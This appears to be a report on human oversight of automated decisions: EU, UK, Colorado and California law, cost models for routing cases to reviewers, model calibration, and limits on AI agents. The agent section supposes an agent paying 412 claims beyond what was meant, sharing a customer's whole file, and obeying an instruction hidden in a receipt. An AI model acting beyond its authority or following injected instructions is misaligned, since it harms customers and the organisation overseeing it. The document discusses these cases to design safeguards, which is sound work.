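The person must do this for every decision. The ICO considers spot checks insufficient because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. If the retailer refuses 2,000 claims a month and an employee rechecks 100 of them, the other 1,900 remain automated decisions in law. Rechecking a sample is still a sensible way to estimate the error rate.

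Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement. The ICO contrasts this with an HR manager who receives an alert that an employee has often been late, looks at the attendance data and then decides to issue a warning. The organisation should keep a record of what the person did.

The ICO argues that software which merely applies a simple rule set by a person may not be making a decision at all, as when a shop accepts some payment cards and rejects others. Organisations can probably rely on this exception only for rules that involve no judgement about the person. They could wrongly read it as exempting any fixed threshold, including one that suspends people. The attendance alert also rests on a fixed number of late arrivals, and the ICO still pointed out that a manager had made the decision.

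All of this comes from draft guidance that the ICO published on 31 March 2026. It was still a draft in June, so anyone relying on the details should first check for a final version. The requirement of meaningful involvement is in the legislation itself.

### Colorado and the score that somebody saw

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and the most detailed new rules come from two states. Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act replaces a 2024 law that never took effect, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

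The law covers "consequential" decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. It doesn't forbid automating them, but it imposes duties when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A score that a person considers can easily meet that test, so the law covers many decisions that the European rules would treat as made by a human.

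The organisation must then tell people in advance that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask for corrections to inaccurate data and for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado General Assembly requires the reviewer to have training, the authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the system's purpose, limitations and main factors. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". For a rejected job applicant, that presumably means reading the application and not only the score.

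Outsiders often cannot tell whether a score influenced anyone. Colorado's attorney general addressed this in rules adopted on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the central provision. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the organisation reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision.

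The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently analysed substantial information other than the score, had enough time to do so, and had the necessary authority and expertise. Evidence that the organisation decided against the system's output also helps. In one of Staney's examples, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list can't.

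If the employer successfully rebuts the presumption, the law's notice and review duties don't apply to the decision. Other laws determine whether the employer discriminated against anyone. If the presumption stands and a rejected candidate asks for a human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, and may not use AI to help with it.

Business groups objected to the presumption while the rules were in draft. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, said that it "penalizes accuracy". The October draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if a person had seen the output and the decision was consistent with it. The presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion independently, and Crenshaw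 argued that this weakens the incentive to have people review anything. The adopted wording, as Staney quotes it, seems to apply the presumption whenever someone saw the output, whether or not they agreed with it. This removes the odd focus on agreement but covers more decisions.

A reviewer who almost always agrees with the system may still be reviewing properly. Suppose a system is right in 97 of 100 cases. A perfect reviewer would agree with it 97 times, and a reviewer who approves everything without looking would agree 100 times. A difference of three cases is too small to prove much about any one reviewer. But this is also a reason to put the burden of proof on the organisation, since only the organisation can record what its reviewer read and for how long. Businesses that review cases properly will mostly have to write down what they already do, although this adds real work for a small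 team with many cases.

CCIA, a technology industry association, objected in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) that the threshold in Colorado's law is much lower than California's. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations argued in October that many of the draft rules would let organisations continue to avoid responsibility for harm. Their criticism also has some merit, because the statute limits human review to what is commercially reasonable, only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 most organisations get 60 days to correct a violation before facing action.

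It isn't clear when enforcement will begin. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026. Staney reports that a court order has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge's ruling, and that the adopted rules weren't yet final on 3 December. The Chamber had asked for the first obligations to start at least twelve months after the final rules were published. An organisation with affected decisions should still prepare for 1 January, because it can't record afterwards how its reviewers decided.

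### California

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. This means that the business relies on the software's output for a significant decision and no person is involved. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two states in *A view from DC*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

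Under the regulations, a reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules don't apply to a business that can show all this. It could use much the same records to help rebut Colorado's presumption.

The regulations cover finance, housing, education, employment and health care, but not insurance or government services, which Colorado includes. Small businesses are often exempt, because the regulations apply to a company only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no such exemption for small organisations.

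A business covered by California's rules must describe the system before using it and offer people either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for some systems that only assess people for admission or hiring, if the systems work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

California's legislators have also tried to regulate dismissals directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one such bill in 2025. Its 2026 successor, SB 947, aimed to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Employers there should check whether it became law, because the privacy regulations alone would let them automate a dismissal and offer an appeal afterwards.

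### Applying the rules to a refused claim and a suspended account

| Jurisdiction and law | Trigger | Required human role | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | A person weighs each case first, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, a person intervenes on request | 25 May 2018 |
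| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system, even one that only advises | Trained people with authority oversee the system and can override or stop it | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU: Platform Work Directive | A platform restricts, suspends or ends a worker's account | A person decides, and the platform answers a request for review within two weeks | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
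| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A person intervenes on request; tighter limits for sensitive data | 5 February 2026 |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | A system's output materially influences a consequential decision | A trained person reviews an adverse decision on request, where commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold |
| California: privacy regulations | Software makes a significant decision without human involvement | The business offers an opt-out or an appeal to a person, with exceptions | 1 January 2027 |

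The retailer can automate the approval of warranty claims in full with little legal risk in any of these places, because paying a claim in full takes nothing from the customer. Refusing a claim is riskier in Europe, because it denies the customer something that the contract or consumer law may entitle them to. That is arguably a legal effect, whatever the price of the product. A lawyer could reply that the customer keeps the right and can still sue, and that $25 for a kettle isn't a significant loss. Neither judgment discussed above settles the point.

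In the EU, the cautious choice is to have an employee review every refusal, which may cost the retailer less than it fears. Employees refused a fifth of the old claims the retailer analysed. At that rate there would be 2,000 refusals a month, and reviewing them for six minutes each would take 200 hours, slightly more than one full-time employee works. The employee has to look at the photos and be free to pay the claim. Even if the review counts in law, six minutes may not be enough to catch the system's errors.

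In the UK, the retailer could let the system refuse claims on its own if the photos and messages contain no sensitive data and the retailer offers the required safeguards. The Colorado and California laws don't list product warranties among the areas they cover. But the retailer should check whether any extended cover it sells in Colorado is legally insurance, because refusing a claim would then be a decision about insurance and the law may apply.

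The same analysis applies to the retailer's chatbot. When customers abandon claims after its reply about water damage, the retailer never receives those claims and no employee weighs them, so the retailer would have a hard time showing human involvement.

Suspending the marketplace account is riskier in Europe because the seller may lose their whole income. The GDPR protects people, so it covers a sole trader but generally not a limited company. On weekdays a fraud analyst decides, and if the analyst really examines the complaints and delivery records first, the decision isn't automated. At weekends a rule suspends any account with five complaints in a day. That closely resembles what Uber's software did, even though the rule is simple and the analyst looks at the account on Monday. Under the UK rules the marketplace might argue that a fixed threshold isn't a decision by the system, but that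 argument could well fail because a count of complaints is a judgement about the seller's conduct.

Other laws could apply to the suspension, depending on the account and the reason. If the account belonged to a courier, the Platform Work Directive would require a human decision. If the marketplace suspended a seller over illegal or prohibited listings, the EU's Digital Services Act could prevent it from deciding the seller's complaint by automated means alone. A seller's account falls outside the areas listed in Colorado's law, which also excludes fraud prevention. California's rules probably don't apply either, since the seller isn't applying for a job, a loan or anything else on their list.

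The marketplace can fix the weekend problem by putting an analyst on call. If its 40 suspensions a month are spread evenly over the week, only 11 or 12 fall on a Saturday or Sunday.

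## Choosing what the system decides alone

Even where the law lets software make a decision, the organisation has to choose whether the software should. It can first sort the decisions in its decision register into types, because a stock order and a suspended account need different treatment. It can then sort individual cases within a type, so that the system decides the easy warranty claims alone and a person sees the doubtful ones. This second step is called routing, and a short calculation shows which cases are worth a person's time.

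### Sorting decisions by type

A typical tool for the first step is the matrix in *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), a paper from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR). The matrix rates each decision on ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (what happens if the answer is wrong). The paper draws on 29 interviews with executives at nine companies, and the examples for the matrix come from One New Zealand, a telecom company.

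| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, while a person watches for patterns. Example: selecting customers for a marketing campaign | Consequential: automate within firm limits, while people handle exceptions. Example: upgrading a customer's phone plan |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: AI proposes and people choose. Example: ideas for a campaign | Strategic: people decide with the help of AI analysis. Example: balancing demand and capacity in the network |

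This is a reasonable start, but the evidence for it is limited. Interviews can show how companies divide decisions, but not whether the division works, and the One New Zealand examples rest partly on material the company approved. A single decision point can also belong in two cells. For example, a retailer decides at the same step on a claim for a kettle bought five years ago, which is clear-cut, and a claim for a phone with a hairline crack, which could go either way.

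The matrix also gives too little weight to three other properties of a decision. One is whether anyone can undo it. MIT CISR treats this as part of risk, but it's better to rate it separately, as the decision register does, because a large error that the retailer can reverse before the evening may do less harm than a small one that it can't. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire for automation projects, assigns each project one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. The level varies with how long the decision's effects last and how reversible they are. In an older version of the page, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described the effects of decisions at the lowest level as reversible and brief, and those at the highest as irreversible and perpetual.

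How soon people notice errors also matters. If an update makes the warranty system refuse 50 valid claims a day and complaints reveal the error after three days, the retailer has 150 customers to repay. If nobody notices for 90 days, it has 4,500.

Finally, a system can get many cases wrong at once. An employee who mistakes a manufacturing fault for impact damage affects only the claims they handle, but a system with the same weakness gets every such claim wrong. Rating only the harm from one wrong decision doesn't account for this, so a decision that does little harm when wrong can look low-risk even if the system makes it 10,000 times a month.

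For the retailer and the online marketplace, the result might look like this:

| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | When do errors show? | Can many fail at once? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder kettles | Until the supplier ships | Within weeks, when stock runs out or piles up | Yes, if one forecast covers a whole category | The system decides, up to a daily spending limit |
| Pay a warranty claim | Rarely | Perhaps never | Yes, if people learn which photos fool the system | The system decides, except in doubtful cases |
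| Refuse a warranty claim | Mostly | Perhaps never | Yes | A person sees doubtful cases, or every refusal where the law is strict |
| Suspend a seller | Partly | Weeks later | Yes | A person decides |

### When a review is worth its cost

"Doubtful" needs a number. Let p be the chance that the system is wrong about a case and L the loss from an error. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A review costs k, and the reviewer corrects a share c of the system's wrong decisions, known as the catch rate. With a review, the expected cost is therefore k plus the loss from the errors that the reviewer misses, which is p × (1 − c) × L. The review is cheaper when

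p × c × L > k.

Suppose an error on a warranty claim costs €150 on average. A review takes 12 minutes of an employee's time at €30 an hour, so k is €6. Reviewers catch 70% of errors, a rate the retailer has to measure rather than assume. A review is worthwhile if p is above 6 ÷ (0.7 × 150), or about 5.7%.

The retailer's 10,000 monthly claims fall into three groups:

| Claims | Error rate | Errors | Errors a review would catch | Loss avoided | Cost of review | Net benefit |
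|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 1% | 70 | 49 | €7,350 | €42,000 | −€34,650 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 70 | €10,500 | €12,000 | −€1,500 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 140 | €21,000 | €6,000 | €15,000 |

Only the last group is worth reviewing. Reviewing it cuts errors from 370 to 230 a month, and the total cost of errors and reviews from €55,500 to €40,500. Reviewing everything would leave only 111 errors but raise the total cost to €76,650.

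*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler version of the rule that assumes the reviewer is always right. The system acts alone if its chance of being right is at least 1 − k/L. For the retailer this threshold would be 96%, so a person would review every claim with more than a 4% chance of error, including those in the middle group, where reviews cost more than they save.

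The share of errors that reviewers catch deserves as much attention as the model. If reviewers accept nearly everything and catch only 20% of errors, reviewing the riskiest 1,000 claims prevents 40 errors a month. That saves €6,000, the same amount the retailer pays for the 200 hours of review. The retailer could truthfully tell customers that people check the difficult claims, but it would gain nothing from the reviews.

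### When reviewers change right decisions

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake, a false override, in which they change a decision that was right. If they do this to a share f of the right decisions they see, and each such mistake also costs L, a review is worthwhile when

p × c × L − (1 − p) × f × L > k.

If reviewers wrongly change 1% of correct decisions (f = 1%), the retailer's threshold rises from 5.7% to about 7%. In the riskiest group, that means eight of the 800 correct decisions, so the monthly total falls to 238 errors instead of 230. At a catch rate of 20%, reviewing this group loses €1,200 instead of breaking even.

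Reviewing the 7,000 claims in the safest group would catch 49 errors and introduce about 69. When the system's error rate is below about 1.4%, reviews by these employees would introduce more errors than they catch, so they would not be worth doing even if they cost nothing. A manager who responds to a scandal by ordering a review of every case can therefore increase the number of mistakes.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a related rule for AI agents that can pass a task to a more capable one. At the last step of a task, the agent should pass it on if its own chance of being right is below q − k/L, where q is a single number for the chance that the second opinion is right, k is the cost of getting that opinion, and L is the loss from a wrong decision. The formula also works when the second opinion comes from a person. For a reviewer who is right 97% of the time, it also gives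 the retailer a threshold of a 7% chance of error, of which 3 points reflect the reviewer's own mistakes and 4 the cost of the review.

### Learning to defer

If reviews cost nothing, the best policy is to give each case to either the system or a person, whichever is more likely to be right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves this for when all errors are equally bad. Earlier research, going back to 1970, let a model decline to answer for a fixed penalty and did not consider who would answer instead. In learning to defer, the training data also include what people decided in the same cases, so the software can learn where people do better.

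Mozannar and Sontag show that training a model first and then comparing its confidence with an estimate of the expert's can fail if the model is too simple to handle every kind of case. Suppose that employees judge cracked screens well but often misread extended warranties. A simple model trained on all claims may be mediocre at both. If its designers train it together with the rule for handing over claims, it can leave the screens to the employees and become good at extended warranties.

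A retailer that buys a finished model can't do this, but it can still learn from old claims which ones to hand over, and even that can help. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied eye photographs that doctors use to diagnose a complication of diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs and an algorithm on 4%. Dividing the photographs between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, and leaving the easier photographs to the algorithm let several doctors examine each of the harder ones. The researchers calculated the 3.5% figure from diagnoses the doctors had already made, so it doesn't show how a clinic would perform with such a system.

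### When reviewers run out of time

In practice, the retailer has a fixed number of staff, although we have so far assumed it could buy as many reviews as it wanted at €6 each. With 240 reviewer hours a month, employees can spend 14.4 minutes on each of 1,000 doubtful claims, more than the 12 they need. If the number of doubtful claims rises to 1,400 after Christmas, they have only 10.3 minutes for each.

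The retailer can let its reviewers hurry through all 1,400 doubtful claims, or it can keep the 12 minutes and leave 200 of them to the system. If 20% of the 1,400 decisions are wrong, there are 280 errors. Careful reviews of 1,200 claims catch 168 of them. Hurried reviews of all 1,400 catch more only if they find over 60% of the errors. A retailer that has never measured how review time affects the share of errors caught should probably keep the 12 minutes and raise the threshold, so that the system decides the least risky of these claims.

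Tiredness has a similar effect. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a routing system that accounts for how many cases a reviewer has already handled. In one of their example curves, a reviewer's accuracy rises from 90% to 100% during a short warm-up and then sinks towards 70%. Their system was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance. But the reviewers were simulated, so the result shows only that the method works if people tire in roughly this way.

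When there is a backlog, each case sent for review delays the ones behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in k. The best policy in the paper still has a threshold, but the threshold changes with the length of the queue, so a claim that deserves a review on a quiet day may not deserve one when 300 claims are waiting. Accounting for the queue made no difference in simulations when experts cleared each case before the next arrived, but it made a large difference when cases piled up. A moving threshold is efficient, but it makes a customer's chance of a human review depend on how long the queue is that day.

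When time is short, it can be better to review a case with a lower risk of error if reviewers are more likely to correct it. For example, a reviewer may have time for only one of two claims, where an error in either would cost €150. The system has a 20% chance of being wrong about a blurry crack in the first claim, which reviewers resolve correctly 30% of the time. It has a 10% chance of being wrong about a purchase date in the second, which reviewers can look up and correct 95% of the time. The expected savings are €9 from reviewing the crack and €14.25 from reviewing the date.

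Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, using 720 answers, half of them wrong, and enough capacity to review a fifth. They compared a ranking by risk alone with one that also considered how correctable and how serious each error was. Both rankings sent almost the same number of wrong answers to the reviewer, but about 43 of these were correctable under the first and 102 under the second. The researchers planted the errors and defined by rule which ones were correctable, so the size of the gain may differ with real reviewers. The second ranking never selected answers that overstated the scope of the evidence, because these are hard to correct. An organisation that ranks cases this way needs another check for the types of error that are always ranked last.

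### Whether the system's confidence means anything

All these calculations need p, and p usually comes from the system itself. The system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that two models that are both right 90% of the time aren't interchangeable, because one may signal which answers are doubtful while the other may not. None of the model reports it examined gives a figure for calibration, so a buyer usually has to measure it.

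This requires old cases with reliable answers. Suppose that employees carefully recheck 1,200 past claims and group them by the system's own estimate of its chance of error:

| System's estimate | Claims rechecked | Wrong | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.5% to 2% | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Over 2% | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The system is badly overconfident, so a retailer that applied the 5.7% threshold to the raw estimates might review almost no claims. But the estimates put the claims in the right order, so the retailer can replace the estimates with the measured rates. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes the general form of this correction, which is to fit an adjustment to the scores on one set of data and apply it to new cases.

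The sample leaves some doubt about whether to review the middle group. With 20 errors in 400 claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, a range that includes the threshold. A wrong choice near the threshold costs little, however. If the true rate were 8%, reviewing the group would save the retailer only €4,800 a month.

Calibration alone isn't enough either. At this retailer, 370 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, so a system that reported a 3.7% chance of error for every claim would be perfectly calibrated. But it would be useless for routing, because identical scores give no basis for choosing which claims to review first.

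### How well language models know when they are wrong

In recent tests, language models' confidence is often too high but still somewhat informative. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry and estimate its chance of solving each. For the 87 problems that counted, the average estimate was 61.7%, but the model solved nine (10.3%). When a solved problem was compared with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model solved about 5% of the problems it rated at 50–59% and three of the eight it rated at 80–89%. Forecasting success on an unsolved problem is harder than judging an answer about a warranty, so the size of the overestimate here is weak evidence of how overconfident a model would be in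 ordinary office work.

The models differ widely on easier questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it's wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses at random and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Five models did worse than that. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester's 0.105. Greater accuracy also improves the Brier score, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

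*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on something closer to routine work, asking each of 41 questions about financial documents three times. When the folder contained only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers and got 21 of them wrong. A rule that sends answers below 90% confidence to a person would have sent none of them. The same rule would have worked fairly well for Fable 5, which reported confidence below 90% in 26 answers, including eight of its 13 errors.

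*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that when six models judged an author's age from a text, for five of them the model's confidence was either unrelated to correctness or lower for right answers than for wrong ones. This was one narrow task, but it's a good reason for an organisation to check how well confidence matches correctness on its own cases.

An organisation also should not leave the model to choose when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and hotel bookings, and told them how accurate their predictions were likely to be. GPT-5-mini tended to act alone once its likely accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only at 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini to treat an error as four times as bad as asking for help, and letting it reason for longer, raised the share of its choices that were best under that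 weighting from 65% to 87%. It seems simpler to have the model report its confidence and let ordinary software apply the threshold.

Past human decisions may be a better guide to which cases a system can decide alone than the model's stated confidence. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a medical system that sorts patients' drug records into successive courses of treatment and bases its confidence on how doctors ruled in similar cases. In a simulation, this method needed 28% fewer reviews to bring the remaining errors down to 5% than using the model's stated confidence did. A retailer with years of warranty decisions could try the same approach if it trusts those decisions.

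### How the set-up changes who gets a review

Small changes in the set-up can change which cases reach a person, even with the same model and threshold. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups with different instructions. They differed, for example, in whether the model saw worked examples or had to reason before answering. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels from different set-ups.

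Yorke then applied the same review rule to all eight set-ups, flagging any answer with a score below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers, depending on the set-up. At those rates, a retailer with 10,000 claims a month would have to review between 90 and 4,100 of them.

In the standard set-up, the rule flagged 36% of the answers. Of the rest, 83.6% were right, compared with 69.6% of all answers, so the score identified doubtful answers. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the accuracy of the rest hardly changed. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic at one position in its output. When the reasoning came first, that position could fall before the final answer, which probably explains the result.

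The experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident, and Yorke didn't test human reviewers. It also used GPT-4o, which is an old model. But an organisation could easily make the same mistake, because the system's accuracy wouldn't reveal it. Whenever anyone changes the instructions, the model or the way the software extracts the score, the organisation should recheck how many cases go to a person and how accurately the system decides the rest.

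Comparing several answers doesn't catch errors that all the set-ups make. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' choice. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but a rule that sends a question to a person only when the set-ups disagree would have sent none of them. Sánchez found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, so using models from different companies helps less than one might hope.

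### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Routing by confidence inevitably hides the system's high-confidence errors from reviewers. After the retailer reviews its riskiest 1,000 claims, 230 errors remain. Reviewers missed 60 of these in the claims they checked. The other 170 are in the two groups that nobody reviewed, so better reviewing can't reduce them.

Other routing systems also leave some errors unreviewed. In an example with financial questions, *Pinocchio* (2026) found that reviewing the least confident half of the answers would catch 83% of the errors and miss the other 17%.

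The errors that slip through can also be concentrated in the cases that matter most. In *DelistBench*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models whether and when companies had announced that their shares would leave a stock exchange. For each model, they set a threshold meant to keep errors among the automatically accepted records to 5%, then tested it on 300 new records. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the threshold accepted 177 records, of which 12 (6.8%) were wrong, slightly above the target. All 12 errors were among the 17 accepted records where a company had made an announcement. The other 160 were right, mostly because nothing had happened and the model correctly reported that.

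The retailer could make the same mistake if it looked only at the overall error rate. If most of the claims the system decides alone are easy payments, the rate will look low even if many refusals are wrong. The retailer should calculate the rate separately for payments and refusals, and for groups such as product types. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting the share of cases the system decides alone, the rate of critical errors among them, and the reviewers' workload. It also recommends choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it once on another.

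Overconfidence can also sustain itself. Saketos and colleagues note that a system which learns only from reviewed cases gets no feedback on the answers it accepts. If the system overestimates its accuracy on claims for a new phone, for example, it stops sending them to a person, and nobody corrects the error. Their method therefore uses a cautious estimate of the system's accuracy at each confidence level and sends more cases to experts until enough reviews support a higher estimate.

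A simpler protection is to have a person review a random sample of the cases the system is confident about. The 1,000 doubtful claims take 200 of the retailer's 240 reviewer hours, which leaves time for 200 of these. That is too few to measure a small error rate precisely, but enough to notice if a tenth of the system's confident decisions are wrong.

### Rights and other things without a price

The most serious objection to the routing rule concerns L. A customer with a valid claim is entitled to a repair or a refund, and someone who loses an account has an interest in being heard by a person. Critics can reasonably say that neither is an amount to weigh against 12 minutes of an employee's time. Adding up harms also makes one ruined livelihood equal to many small annoyances if the totals match.

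The way organisations estimate L makes the objection stronger. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, measured the cost of an error as the business lost when customers left because of undetected mistakes. By that measure, a wrong decision costs nothing if the person it harms stays. A retailer using this method might set L at €300 for a loyal customer and €60 for a one-time customer, giving thresholds of 2.9% and 14.3%. If the system had a 10% chance of being wrong about each of them, only the loyal customer would get a human review, although both hold the same warranty.

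The retailer can avoid that result by using one L for everyone and including the customer's own loss. It can also count machine errors more heavily than human ones, as Raghu and colleagues allow in their calculation. Neither change removes the objection in principle, because a large enough saving still outweighs any finite L.

Rights are better treated as limits on the calculation. The organisation first sets aside the decisions that a person must weigh, either because the law requires it or because the organisation thinks it owes people that, and applies the calculation only to the rest. Companies already set such limits for other reasons. According to MIT CISR, the telecoms company One New Zealand decided that it must never get a price wrong for a customer, and chose which customer interactions to automate with that in mind.

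This reply is convincing about who should decide, but less so about whether the decisions will be correct. If a person must review every refusal and reviewers catch 70% of errors, 30% of the wrong refusals will still stand. A limit such as "never get a price wrong" needs a different design, for example one in which ordinary software looks up the price and the language model can't alter it.

Limits on what the system decides alone also cost money. If the retailer has a person review all 2,000 monthly refusals for 12 minutes each, it needs 400 hours a month but has only 240. It has to hire roughly one more employee, or cut each review to about seven minutes and have no time left for doubtful payments.

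## Setting limits on AI agents that carry out process steps

The routing rule depends on the system giving one answer for each claim and ordinary software then acting on it. An AI agent also carries out the steps before and after the answer. If the retailer gives an agent access to the mailbox, the claims system and the payment account, a confidence threshold controls only part of the risk, because the agent can do harm in a step that nobody listed as a decision.

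### What changes when the agent chooses the steps

Since the agent chooses its own steps, the retailer can't list them in advance. For example, the agent might ask a manufacturer for advice about a claim and attach the customer's whole file, including their home address. But the retailer can list everything the agent's tools allow, so it is better to set limits on the tools.

Errors can also carry from one case to the next if the agent keeps notes. For example, it might misread an email and record that a supplier has recalled a kettle. It may then pay every claim for that kettle until someone finds the note, and each payment will look consistent with the ones before it.

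A single instruction can also start many actions. Suppose a manager asks the agent to settle the old water damage claims, meaning a dozen that a supervisor has already approved. The agent finds 412 old claims that mention water and pays them all at €150 each, a total of €61,800. An employee with the same misunderstanding would probably have asked somebody before paying them all.

### The manifesto's framed autonomy

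Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026) propose a general way to govern such agents in *Agentic Business Process Management*, a research manifesto published in March by academics and people from companies such as SAP and IBM. They distinguish automation, in which software executes predefined tasks exactly as specified, from autonomy, in which an agent chooses how to reach a given goal. The distinction is useful because many steps need no autonomy. An agent might need it to work out what a customer wants from three blurry photos and an angry email, but not to transfer €80 to that customer.

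An autonomous agent needs what the manifesto calls process awareness, the assurance that its inner workings conform to the organisation's processes, constraints and goals. A "frame" provides this with a set of obligations, permissions and prohibitions within which the agent may choose freely. The warranty agent, for example, might be obliged to answer every customer within 14 days, permitted to ask for more photos, and prohibited from paying the same claim twice.

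The manifesto illustrates a frame with an agent that must reject student assignments handed in late. Detailed instructions would tell it to look up the student, record the rejection in a database and send an email. A single rule against deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student could replace all three instructions and let the agent choose its own steps. But that rule alone doesn't require the agent to record the rejection, so whoever writes such a rule has to notice what it no longer requires.

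The main example is a company taking on new suppliers. A buyer agent regularly asks suitable suppliers for quotes, compares the quotes and chooses a supplier. Supplier agents must then deliver within the time set in their contracts. Some of these agents are AI systems and others are people. An agent can have its own goals, such as a supplier's goal of serving only one region.

A frame can cover one agent, a group or the whole process, and the choice matters when agents spend money. Suppose the company has five buyer agents and a spending limit of €1 million a quarter. If each agent applies the limit but has no access to the others' orders, together they could spend €5 million. The company can give each agent €200,000, which keeps the total within the limit, but one agent may run out while another has money left. It can also send every order through a central system that tracks total spending.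 Calvanese and colleagues mention both approaches, and note that local limits also contain the damage if an agent is manipulated.

The manifesto reports no test results for any of this. The supplier example is an illustration, and the manifesto deliberately leaves open how to build the frames and calls for empirical research to confirm or challenge its assumptions. The problems it lists as unsolved include how to write frames down, how to enforce them in the systems that large companies run, and how to get agents to comply consistently. It also envisages agents that rewrite the process, which raises separate problems of control. The manifesto provides useful vocabulary, but an organisation that wants to start using an agent next month needs more conventional limits.

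### Limiting what the agent can reach and spend

Least access means giving the agent only the data and tools its task requires. The warranty agent needs to read the claim and the purchase record, add notes and request a payment. It doesn't need to delete anything or read other customers' files. This limit prevents whole categories of error, since an agent without permission to delete records can't delete them by mistake, by misunderstanding or because of an instruction hidden in a receipt. Restricting access takes work to set up, and the agent gets stuck on unusual claims. These drawbacks tempt people to widen its access, intending the change to be temporary.

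Caps on spending and volume limit how far an error can spread before someone notices. Once the doubtful claims have gone to people, the agent handles about 300 claims a day. If it pays four in five of them and passes the rest to an employee, it spends about €36,000 a day. If the retailer sets a daily cap of €50,000 and a fault makes the agent pay ten times the right amount, the agent stops after 33 payments. Without the cap, it would spend €360,000 that day.

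The same cap would miss a fault that made the agent pay every claim, because 300 payments of €150 come to only €45,000. To catch this fault, the retailer can also stop the agent when it has paid more than 90% of the last 200 claims. This limit would take effect roughly 100 claims after the fault began. Caps also stop legitimate work. If claims rise by 40% after Christmas, normal spending reaches €50,400 a day and the last few customers have to wait.

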